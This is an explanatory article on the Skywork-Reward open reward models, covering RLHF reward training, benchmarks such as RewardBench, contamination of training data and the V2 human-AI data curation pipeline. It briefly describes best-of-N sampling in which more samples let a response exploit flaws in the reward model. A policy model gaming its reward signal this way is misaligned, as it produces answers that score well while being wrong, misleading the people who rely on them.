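# Skywork-Reward and Skywork-Reward-V2: open reward models and what their benchmark scores show

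## What a reward model does and how it is tested

Skywork-Reward is a family of reward models, which are language models adapted to give a numerical score to a response to a prompt and trained to score preferred responses higher. Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, released the first two in September 2024 with open weights that anyone can download and run. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), published that October, describes training them on about 80,000 public comparisons. At the time, the models ranked first and seventh on RewardBench, the first public leaderboard for reward models. The second generation, eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, followed in July 2025. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the best results of any open reward model on seven benchmarks, after training on 26 million comparisons. The V2 paper appeared at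 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026 under a different title, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. Both releases drew attention partly because the models themselves had little that was new. They were fairly small and used a standard design and training objective, and the team attributed their success to the choice of data.

### From preferences to a single number

A program can check a sum against the known result or run code against its tests, but there is no such test for tact, clarity or usefulness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses examples of people's choices to learn what makes a response good. Developers first collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Human annotators supplied the labels in early work; language models now supply many of them.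 The developers then train a reward model on the pairs. Finally, they have the language model they want to improve, called the policy, write responses to a set of prompts, score each response with the reward model, and adjust the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This last step commonly uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually with a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Human judgment enters only through the labels, so any error the reward model learns from them can pass into the policy.

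An ordinary language model ends in a layer that gives one number for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Developers often make a reward model by replacing this layer with a linear layer that has a single output (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *RewardBench*). The rest of the network keeps what it has learned about language, mathematics and code. The input is a prompt and one response, and the output is one number, the reward. The Skywork team built its 2024 models from two existing chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-27B-it, giving each a new final layer with random starting weights.

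The training data contain no such numbers. They record only which of two responses was better. The link between the two comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns two scores into the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one:

P(chosen beats rejected) = exp(r_chosen) / (exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected)) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, the Bradley-Terry loss:

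loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the model gives the chosen response a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. The difference is 2, the predicted preference is σ(2) = 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the predicted preference falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13. Equal scores give a predicted preference of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same loss as 3 and 1, so a reward has no natural zero. Training also never compares responses to different prompts, so a 3 on one prompt and a 1 on another need not mean that the first answer is better. The raw scores of two reward models do not share a scale either.

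The loss also helps explain why label quality matters so much. Each pair pushes its two scores apart with strength 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.12 when the model scores the chosen response two points higher and 0.88 when it scores it two points lower. Training therefore concentrates on the model's mistakes, which is usually desirable. But if the label is wrong, a model that ranks the responses correctly by two points receives the larger push, about seven times the smaller one, in the wrong direction.

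### Judges, generative reward models and best-of-N

All the Skywork-Reward models are discriminative reward models, meaning that they output a single number. The main alternative is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to choose the better of two responses. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) classes such judges as generative reward models because they give their verdict as text. Other generative reward models are trained specifically for the task, often to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but an implicit reward can then be calculated from how much more probable a response is under the trained policy than under the original model.

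A judge can give reasons and follow written criteria that change from one task to the next, but its verdict may depend on which response comes first in the prompt. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, therefore ran each judge twice on every pair, with the order swapped, and counted contradictory verdicts as errors. A discriminative model scores each response separately, so the order cannot affect its scores. It also needs less computation when there are many candidates, because 32 responses need 32 scores but form 496 pairs.

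Because scoring takes little compute, a reward model can also be used to select responses without further training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If a language model solves a certain problem in 40% of its attempts, the probability that at least one of four independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. Picking one of the four at random would give a correct answer 40% of the time, while a perfect reward model would reach 87%. A real one usually lands somewhere between, though it can do worse than chance if it systematically gives high scores to a certain kind of wrong answer.

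A larger N does not always help, because more samples raise the odds that one exploits a flaw in the reward model as well as the odds that one is correct. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) plots the true quality of the selected answer as N rises from 1 to 32. Many reward models showed this kind of over-optimization on a set of programming problems.

### RewardBench

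The direct test of a reward model is to train a language model with it and see how good the result is. That is slow and expensive, so researchers use a stand-in: they take pairs whose better response is already known and count how often the reward model gives it the higher score. RewardBench, published in March 2024, was the first benchmark to do this across a broad range of tasks. It has 2,985 pairs from 23 subsets, in four categories:

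- Chat (358 pairs) sets clearly better answers to everyday requests against clearly worse ones. Some pairs put GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model.
- Chat Hard (456 pairs) consists largely of trick cases, such as a fluent response that answers a slightly different question.
- Safety (740 pairs) includes dangerous or offensive requests, where the chosen response is a refusal, and 250 harmless requests with alarming words in them, where the chosen response is a proper answer.
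- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) puts correct code against code with bugs, in six programming languages, and reference solutions to mathematics problems against faulty ones.

The score for a category is the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, and guessing gives 50%. The exception is Reasoning, where the 447 mathematics pairs together count as much as the 984 coding pairs. The overall score in the Skywork papers is the plain average of the four categories. Lambert and colleagues originally added a fifth part, made up of older preference test sets, at half weight, and scores published in 2024 can differ for this reason alone. For example, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scores 89.0 with the fifth part and 90.8 without it.

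Because the categories differ so much in size, averaging over them gives individual pairs very different weights. One Chat pair moves the total by 0.07 points and one coding pair by 0.013. The best models in the RewardBench paper already scored 97% or more on Chat, while the leading model scored only 76.8% on Chat Hard. A team could therefore raise its total most by improving on the few hundred adversarial pairs in Chat Hard.

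Zhou and colleagues had three independent annotators compare a small sample of pairs from RewardBench and from their own benchmark. On the RewardBench pairs, the annotators agreed with the given label in 89.1% of harmlessness cases, 74.8% of helpfulness cases and 72.4% of Chat Hard cases. Some of the disagreement may be annotator error, since many Chat Hard pairs are meant to mislead. Still, a model that scores above 90% on Chat Hard agrees with the labels more often than these annotators did, so its score is not quite a measure of how well it matches human preference.

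### The other six benchmarks

RewardBench often pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's, so a reward model can do well by recognising the style of strong models without checking what the response says. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The model scored a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66.

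Later benchmarks deal with this in various ways. RM-Bench takes most pairs from a single model and includes a short, a detailed and a formatted version of each response, so that a wrong answer can have the more attractive style. JudgeBench takes both responses from GPT-4o and uses only questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, consists of two tests, one built from people's votes and one from answers that a program can check. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces pairs with sets of four responses and uses mostly new prompts, to be harder than the original.

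| Benchmark | Material | What the reward model has to do | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts in six domains | Score the one correct response above three wrong ones (chance: 25%); in the "Ties" domain, score all of several correct answers above all the wrong ones | Mixed: automatic checks, language models and manual review |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models | Agree with the user's vote | 6,120 users |
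| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | Score correct responses above incorrect ones, in pairs and in best-of-N | Programs that check the answer |
| RMB | Over 18,000 pairs from 49 kinds of real request | Pick the more helpful or less harmful response, in pairs and from longer lists | Ratings by GPT-4 |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code | Prefer the correct response even when the wrong one is longer or better formatted | Human review, unit tests and known answers |
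| JudgeBench | 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding | Pick the correct one of two similar responses | Known answers |

Scores from different rows are not comparable. Picking the best response from a list is much harder than picking the better of two, because the model fails if it scores even one other response higher. On RMB's helpfulness requests, GPT-4o chose correctly in 81.5% of pairs but in only 63.9% of lists. The labels also come from different sources. PPE Preference measures agreement with a large and varied group of people, some of whom will have voted for a wrong answer that sounded more confident. RMB measures agreement with GPT-4, which matched human annotators on 75.4% of the sampled helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the sampled harmlessness pairs.

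### Contamination

All these tests assume that the reward model was not trained on the test questions. Contamination is the presence of benchmark material, or close copies of it, in training data. If a training set contains a test prompt together with both test responses and the label, the model can memorise the result. If it contains only the prompt, with other responses, the training may still help, but the benefit is harder to predict.

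Researchers usually check for contamination by looking for n-gram overlap, a run of n consecutive words that two texts share. The method is fast enough to check millions of pairs, but it can match unrelated texts that share a stock phrase or a standard instruction, and it misses paraphrases and translations of test questions. A larger n produces fewer false matches but misses more contamination.

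Scores on a leaderboard with public test data can be inflated in several ways, most of which don't involve bad faith. RewardBench took many of its prompts from older public collections, which also feed the datasets developers train on. Language models now write much of the training data too, and they may reproduce test prompts that appeared in their own training data. Anyone can also download the labelled test pairs, score every trial model on them and keep the best. This can inflate a result even if no test question enters the training data. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, so a score near 90% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the best of a dozen equally good models will look better than it is.

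The later benchmarks reduce the risk of leaked test data but do not remove it. Frick and colleagues point out that they can collect fresh votes from Chatbot Arena at any time, and about 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased requests from real users. But PPE Correctness and RM-Bench both draw on MATH, a public set of mathematics problems, and RM-Bench shares other sources with RewardBench, so a single leak could raise several scores. In the autumn of 2024, the maintainers of RewardBench told the Skywork team that about 5,000 prompts in its 80,000-pair dataset might overlap with the benchmark.

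## The 2024 models: 80,000 selected pairs and their overlap with RewardBench

Developers often trained reward models on several hundred thousand preference pairs or more, and Meta used about 2.9 million for Llama 2. For the first Skywork-Reward models, Liu and colleagues wanted a much smaller set focused on important skills such as mathematics and code. They selected 81,973 pairs from seven public datasets containing about 378,000.

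### Selecting the pairs

About 93% of the 378,000 pairs came from four Magpie datasets, which were written entirely by language models. A chat model, given only the marker that opens a user's turn, generated a plausible request. A model then wrote five answers to each request, and ArmoRM, an existing reward model, scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.

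The Skywork team worried that so much synthetic material would outweigh the other three datasets. To reduce it, they ranked the Magpie pairs by the average of the two ArmoRM scores. For example, a pair with scores of 0.16 and 0.14 (average 0.15) would rank above a pair with scores of 0.18 and 0.08 (average 0.13), although the first pair's responses are closer in quality. The ranking favours pairs in which both responses are good over pairs with one obviously bad response. The team found that this worked in practice but did not claim it was the best method.

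ArmoRM often gave higher scores to answers from Llama 3 8B than to answers from the much larger 70B models. Liu and colleagues attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and corrected for it by subtracting 0.1 from every score in Magpie Air, the 8B model's dataset, and 0.05 from every score in the Llama 3 70B dataset. They did not tune these offsets, but the offsets had a large effect, and only 42 of about 98,000 Air pairs were selected.

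The team then kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and 10% of everything else. Half of the Magpie pairs it kept were mathematics and another 14% were code.

The team filtered WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, differently. Its labels record whether a prompt is harmful and whether a response refuses or complies. The team turned these into preference pairs by preferring refusals for harmful prompts and helpful answers for harmless ones. An early reward model, trained on the other datasets, already ranked most of the ordinary pairs correctly, so the team kept only the adversarial pairs, which are deliberately hard to judge. But training on all the adversarial pairs reduced the model's general ability more than it improved safety, so the team kept only those that the early model already ranked correctly.

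This filter is slightly odd, because a model learns little from pairs it already gets right. The filter probably removed many wrong labels, but also some difficult pairs with correct labels. Liu and colleagues say they judged the trade-off on an internal validation set. Skywork says on its page for the original 27B model that the filter improved Safety and left Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning largely unchanged. Those are the four RewardBench categories, which suggests that the team was watching its benchmark scores while it chose the data.

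| Dataset | Available | Pairs kept | Share | Source of the responses | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 98,000 | 29,682 | 36% | Llama 3.1 70B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Ultra | 50,000 | 27,785 | 34% | Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | over 8,000 | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,000 | 7,221 | 9% | People and six language models | People |
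| WildGuardMix | 87,000 | 6,709 | 8% | Eight language models | People |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | 98,000 | 2,030 | 2% | Llama 3 70B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Air | 98,000 | 42 | under 0.1% | Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM |

Another reward model thus supplied nearly three quarters of the labels, and people supplied only about 17%. The team used only the HelpSteer2 pairs whose chosen response had the higher helpfulness rating. OffsetBias consists of pairs in which the rejected response reads well but contains a specific error. It is meant to keep reward models from favoring responses for superficial reasons, such as length.

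### Training and results

The team trained both models for two passes over the data, with 128 pairs per update, or about 1,280 updates in all. To find out what the selection was worth, they also trained the same two base models on the full 378,000 pairs and on Preference 700K, an existing mixture of eight public datasets. The RewardBench scores were:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, overall | Llama-3.1-8B, Chat Hard | Gemma-2-27B, overall | Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard |
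|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 86.9 | 67.3 | 88.1 | 71.7 |
| All 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 84.5 | 92.6 | 87.5 |
| The selected pairs (v0.1) | 92.5 | 87.3 | 93.8 | 91.4 |

Most of the gain came from the choice of datasets, before any filtering, although Liu and colleagues present the result as showing that quality matters more than quantity. Switching from Preference 700K to the full 378,000 pairs added 4.9 points for the 8B model and 4.5 for the 27B model. Discarding four fifths of those pairs then added 0.7 and 1.2. The result is still useful, since training on the smaller set takes much less computation and works at least as well.

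Although the selection favoured mathematics and code, Reasoning scores fell by 0.3 points for the 8B model and 0.6 for the 27B model. The gains were mostly in Chat Hard. One likely reason is that OffsetBias's share of the data grew from about 2% to 10%, and its well-written but faulty responses resemble the trick cases in Chat Hard. The 8B model's lead over ArmoRM, which had labelled most of the 8B model's training data, also comes entirely from Chat Hard, where the 8B model scored 87.3 and ArmoRM scored 76.8. The 8B model scored slightly lower than ArmoRM in the other three categories.

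It is unclear how much the Chat Hard score means. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) compared the 27B model with a 70B reward model they had built at NVIDIA. Their model scored higher in every category except Chat Hard, where it scored 85.7 and Skywork's scored 91.4. On the three Chat Hard subsets with human labels, the two models were within 2.2 points of each other. On the three with GPT-4 labels, Skywork's model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points. Based on the subset sizes, Skywork's lead on Chat Hard amounts to 26 pairs, about 23 of which come from the subsets with GPT-4 labels.

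Wang and colleagues suggest that the Skywork model had learned GPT-4's preferences from OffsetBias, which GPT-4 labelled. They were defending their own model, but the pattern is clear in the scores. OffsetBias may instead have taught the model to spot the kind of error found in those subsets, which would be a real but narrow skill, and the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

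### Loss functions

The team also tried seven alternatives to the Bradley-Terry loss on the 27B model, most of them intended to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. None had a higher overall score:

| Loss | Overall | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 |
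| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 |
| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 |

Focal loss multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted probability that the chosen response wins, so pairs the model already ranks confidently count for less. It did as well as or better than the standard loss everywhere except Chat, where it scored 1.5 points lower, or about five pairs. There is only one result per loss, so a difference that small is little evidence that either is better.

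The failure of cross-entropy is more informative. This loss treats each response separately:

loss = −[log σ(r_chosen) + log(1 − σ(r_rejected))]

Cross-entropy pushes the score of every chosen response above zero and the score of every rejected response below zero, whatever the prompt. It does this even though a rejected answer from Llama 3.1 405B may well be better than a chosen answer elsewhere in the data. The Bradley-Terry loss avoids this conflict because it compares scores only within a pair.

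None of these losses used extra information about the pairs. Wang and colleagues had annotators record how strongly they preferred one response, and multiplied each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by that strength. Their 70B model's score rose from 91.5 to 92.7. So the standard loss was a sensible choice for Skywork's data, but it is not always the best.

### The leaderboard in autumn 2024

In September 2024, Skywork listed its 27B model first on RewardBench with 93.8 and its 8B model third with 92.5. By 1 October, the NVIDIA model was first among more than 140 reward models, with 94.1. Later that month, Skywork released retrained v0.2 versions of both models and listed the 27B model first again with 94.3. The 8B model was seventh with 93.1. The Skywork paper came out after NVIDIA's result, but its main table omits the NVIDIA model and still ranks the original 27B model first.

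The 8B model never led the leaderboard. Skywork claims only that v0.2 ranked first among 8B models, where its score matched that of QRM-Llama3.1-8B to one decimal place. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) wrongly reports that the 8B model ranked first overall.

### The overlap with RewardBench

The retraining followed the warning from RewardBench's maintainers. Nathan Lambert, the first author of the RewardBench paper, published the evidence on GitHub (as natolambert) in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, along with the script that produced it. The script lists every sequence of 7 to 13 consecutive words in each RewardBench prompt and in the opening prompt of each Skywork pair. Two prompts match if they share at least one sequence, and their overlap score is the number of sequences they share.

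Some of the matches are clearly copies. The highest score, 2,128, is for a request to play a kind of "20 Questions" about the user's personality. An unbroken copy of L words contains 7L − 63 sequences of these lengths, so the score fits a shared passage of 313 words. A weaker match may be just a stock phrase, such as "write a function that takes a list of integers and returns". The script also ignores punctuation and one-character words, so it treats two mathematics problems as identical if they differ only in their variable names and single-digit numbers.

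The script found 673 matching RewardBench prompts, of which 233 were mathematics and 297 were code. These figures probably overstate the number of separate problems. The script checks each source dataset in turn, so a prompt that matches two sources counts twice. The six coding subsets, which had 44 to 53 matches each, also contain the same problems in different programming languages, so the 297 coding matches may come from only about 50 problems.

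Lambert traced the contamination to Magpie Ultra and was surprised, because a Magpie model is supposed to generate its own prompts. He guessed that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on some of the RewardBench prompts and that the model had then reproduced them. Meta could have done so without training on RewardBench itself, because the benchmark took some of its prompts from LLMBar, an older test set that had taken some of its own from popular training sets such as Alpaca.

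Lambert added a warning flag to the leaderboard for models known to have been trained on the Skywork data. Other developers had already used the dataset. In *add more contaminated models to the list*, arielgera later proposed flagging more models whose pages listed v0.1 as training data, and the maintainers accepted the change.

The script compares only prompts, not responses or labels. In Magpie Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B wrote new responses and ArmoRM ranked them, so the data is unlikely to contain the test pairs themselves. However, a pair about the same mathematics problem could still have taught the model the correct answer.

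Skywork responded by removing 4,957 pairs from Magpie Ultra, nearly a fifth of that subset, and calling the result v0.2. Liu and colleagues ran Lambert's script on both versions and on two other widely used preference datasets:

| Dataset | Matching RewardBench prompts | Matching training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork v0.2 | 460 | 445 |
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
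| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

After 92% of the matching training prompts were removed, two thirds of the matched test prompts still had a match, because the remaining matches are in other subsets. If the script counted both versions in the same way, the 4,957 pairs from Magpie Ultra matched only 213 test prompts, about 23 pairs per prompt. That looks more like repeated phrasing than thousands of separate leaks. Liu and colleagues considered the remaining overlap minor and probably harmless.

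Preference 700K has more matches than v0.1, though they make up a smaller share of its data. Models trained on it scored only 86.9 and 88.1, so this kind of overlap is not enough to produce a high score.

### Did the overlap raise the scores?

If the overlap had inflated the original scores, removing it should have lowered them. Instead they rose:

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
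|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, v0.1 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8B, v0.2 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| 27B, v0.1 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27B, v0.2 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

The 8B model improved in every category except Chat. The 27B model improved on Chat and fell by 1.5 points on Chat Hard, although Liu and colleagues write that every category except Chat improved. They argue that real contamination would have raised the v0.1 scores, and suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's.

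The team changed the training as well as the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. They used a small validation set to decide when to stop training v0.2, but describe the original training only as two full passes. Early stopping alone might account for half a point. Either retraining on v0.1 with the same stopping rule or removing 4,957 random pairs from Magpie Ultra would have settled this.

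The change between v0.1 and v0.2 could also be due to chance. A copy of Skywork's README lists the 27B v0.2 model at 94.4 overall and 91.9 on Chat Hard, while the paper lists 94.3 and 89.9. The reward scores in the README copy's worked example also differ, which suggests a different training run or software set-up. The two Chat Hard results for nominally the same model are 2 points apart, which is more than the change between v0.1 and v0.2.

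The remaining matches are probably not a serious problem for the team's argument. The team also trained on a version without any matching pairs and reports "virtually identical" results. A leak should have helped most in Reasoning, which contains 530 of the 673 matches, but both models improved there after the removal. On RewardBench 2, where most prompts were new, Malik and colleagues measured 75.8 for the original 27B model and 75.3 for v0.2, so the original does not seem to do well only on leaked questions.

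The overlap probably didn't give Skywork its high scores, though it may have had a small effect. A better test would compare each model's accuracy on the matching and non-matching test prompts. Lambert published the list of matches, but Liu and colleagues give results only for whole categories. Even that test would miss anything the base models had learned before Skywork trained them. If Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on these prompts, removing pairs from the preference data could not undo it.

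If the removed pairs did conflict with RewardBench's preferences, as the Skywork team suggested, then using the test prompts to decide which pairs to remove brought the training data closer to the benchmark. Zhilin Wang, the first author of the NVIDIA paper, later wrote in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025) that the team's intention was hard to determine, but that the episode showed they knew how to select data that produced high scores on a popular benchmark.

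### The unreleased models

The team then raised its scores by selecting the data again. After the first release, they inspected the 80,000 pairs by hand, filtered them with several language models and kept 66,000. Trained on these, the 27B model scored 96.3 and the 8B model 94.9. Adding 20,000 pairs chosen from the Magpie data they had previously discarded raised the scores to 96.8 and 95.5. Overall, the 27B model's average error rate fell from 6.2% to 3.2%, and the team reported no change to the model design or the loss.

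Liu and colleagues did not release these models. They wanted to test them further in their own RLHF training first, and said it was unclear whether the scores reflected a better reward signal or overfitting to RewardBench.

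## Reward-V2: how 40 million pairs were curated and what the models scored

By mid-2025, Liu and colleagues had concluded that open reward models had stopped improving. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 were either built from a 2024 Skywork model or trained on very similar data. For example, *AdaJudge* (2026) notes that URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B is Skywork's 8B model with a new output layer. The strongest open model before V2, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, shares much of its training data with Skywork's 8B model, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. The ranking also changed slowly. A list in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) still places 2024 Skywork models 4th, 6th and 11th as of September 2025.

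The team compared 31 leading models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. RewardBench scores had risen steadily, but average scores on the newer benchmarks had hardly changed. Variants of Skywork's models with a different loss function or architecture often scored higher than the originals on RewardBench but lower on the newer benchmarks.

More public data did not help either. The team trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets, and the best model averaged 69.4 over the seven benchmarks. A model trained on all 39 together averaged 68.9. Some models also learned one kind of preference at the expense of others. The model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes had the best score on PPE Preference, which consists of such votes, but scored only 57.3 on RMB.

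The team therefore set out to relabel and filter existing pairs. They gathered 40 million, over 95% in English, into a collection called SynPref-40M. They had first tried writing new responses to the collected prompts, but found it too expensive at this scale.

### Stage 1: human labels and guided judges

The pipeline started with the 80,000 pairs in v0.2. Language models wrote five attributes for each pair: the task type, whether the choice is objective or subjective, how controversial it is, what qualities a good response should have, and a guideline for judging that pair. When people checked 500 of these, they accepted 96% of the task types and 87% of the objectivity labels, and rated the guidelines 4.0 out of 5 on average.

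Human annotators then decided which response was better. They could see the attributes, search the web and consult frontier language models, but the protocol did not let them leave the decision entirely to a model. For many objective questions, a language model had already marked each response correct or incorrect. The annotators worked on objective, uncontroversial pairs first and discarded any pair they could not judge.

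These decisions became the gold labels. The labels are not purely human judgments, because annotators followed a guideline written by a language model and could often see a model's verdict. Liu and colleagues say this makes the labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences.

The rest of Stage 1 was a loop. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver labels, which came from LLM judges, and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair they calculated p, the probability the model gave to the response that people had chosen. They then retrieved k similar pairs from the unverified pool:

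k = 8, if p ≤ 0.5

k = ⌈8 × (1 − p)⌉, if p > 0.5

The brackets mean rounding up. If p is 0.3, the model has ranked the pair wrongly, and the rule retrieves eight similar pairs. If p is 0.8, the model is right and fairly confident, and the rule retrieves two (8 × 0.2 = 1.6, rounded up). The rule never retrieves more than four pairs for a correct prediction, so most of the new data resembles the model's mistakes.

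The team measured similarity using embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts. Each embedding represents a conversation and its attributes but not the two responses, so the retrieved pairs involve similar tasks but not necessarily the same kind of error.

People labelled some of the new pairs for the gold set, and LLM judges labelled others for the silver set. The team showed each judge up to eight similar pairs with their human labels before it judged a new one. They randomised the order of the two responses, sampled several verdicts from each judge, took the most common, and combined the results across judges. The next round began with a reward model trained on the larger silver set. The team reports results for eight rounds, and Stage 1 covered fewer than a million pairs in total.

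A later revision of the V2 paper lists GPT-OSS-120B among the judges. OpenAI released that model in August 2025, a month after Skywork published the V2 reward models, so at least one listed judge cannot have labelled the data those reward models were trained on.

Fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled pairs over about nine months, with unpaid help from some of the paper's authors. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 100,000 in total. Elsewhere the paper gives a looser upper bound of 500,000 human-verified pairs, which would still be only about 2% of the 26 million pairs in the final training set. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70, so 100,000 labels would have cost $10,000 to $70,000.

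### Stage 2: filtering without further human labels

Almost all of the 40 million pairs were still unchecked. The team sorted them using the best reward model from Stage 1 and a "gold" reward model trained only on the human-verified pairs.

A pair whose existing label disagreed with the best reward model went to the LLM judges, which were again given similar human-labelled examples. A pair could also pass without a new label if the gold reward model and either the best reward model or the judges agreed with the existing one. About 5 million pairs passed on agreement alone, without generating attributes or running a judge.

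This left 26 million pairs, on which the team trained seven of the eight V2 models. For the eighth, the experimental 40M model, they added the 14 million discarded pairs with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Swapping corrects a wrong label without new annotation. But a filter can also discard a pair because the two responses are about equally good, and then a model learns little from either label. Liu and colleagues say that not every discarded pair was wrong, and that they lacked the budget to study the reversed ones thoroughly.

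They did ask people to judge a random sample of pairs that the filter had kept or reversed, and repeated the test with the 2024 Skywork models as the filter:

| Filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Skywork 8B model | 69% | 57% |
| 2024 Skywork 27B model | 72% | 61% |
| Best Stage 1 reward model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
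| Best and gold together | 86% | 92% |

The gold reward model accounts for most of the agreement with people, and adding the best reward model raises it by only 2 to 4 points. People still disagreed with about one kept label in seven. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since people also disagree with each other. When annotators without tools relabelled the gold pairs, they matched the original label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones.

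### How much the curation helped

The whole pipeline took months, so the team could not rerun it for each ablation (an experiment that leaves out one component). Most of the ablations cover only the first round of Stage 1. The starting point was a reward model trained on the filtered seed data, with an average benchmark score of 71.0.

Relabelling by LLM judges alone added 0.1 points, which the team says could be noise. Adding human curation raised the gain to 2.3 points, and showing the judges similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judges may have been too weak to do the job alone. The team could not afford to run the newest reasoning models on so much data.

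A separate experiment varied what the annotators had to work with. The same people labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions:

| What annotators could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, with the attributes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before any relabelling, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labels may not be real. The gain from the full protocol is too large to be explained by those earlier differences. Human curation in this pipeline therefore helped mainly when annotators could look things up and consult a language model.

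Liu and colleagues also measured how often different methods reproduced the gold labels. LLM judges alone matched 75% of the objective labels and 63% of the subjective ones. With human curation and retrieved examples, the figures were 93% and 84%, well above those for unaided people. This comparison somewhat favours the judges, because the annotators who made the gold labels also used language models.

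The longest experiment tracked the average score over eight rounds. For a version without human guidance, the team filtered the same pairs the full pipeline had accumulated, using only the best reward model and LLM judges given no human-labelled examples.

| Training data | Seed | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, uncurated | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
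| The same, plus reversed pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

After eight rounds, the full recipe scored 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without it. The reversed pairs accounted for nearly half of that gap, adding 4.0 points with guidance but only 0.3 without it. This fits the agreement figures, since reversing labels helps only if the filter can identify the wrong ones, and the 2024 models were not much better than chance at that.

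The team used an early version of the collection, with 16 million pairs, to test the effect of data quantity. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in Stage 2 gave no improvement over training on the seed data alone. Adding curated pairs kept raising scores, with the largest gains in Stage 2, which had most of the data. An 8B model outscored the 70B INF-ORM after training on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the mixture, though selecting and labelling those pairs had already taken a large share of the effort.

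The gains also appeared with another base model. The team's reward model based on Google's Gemma-2-2B averaged 74.0, compared with 65.8 for GRM-gemma2-2B, which another developer built on the same base with different data.

### The eight models and their scores

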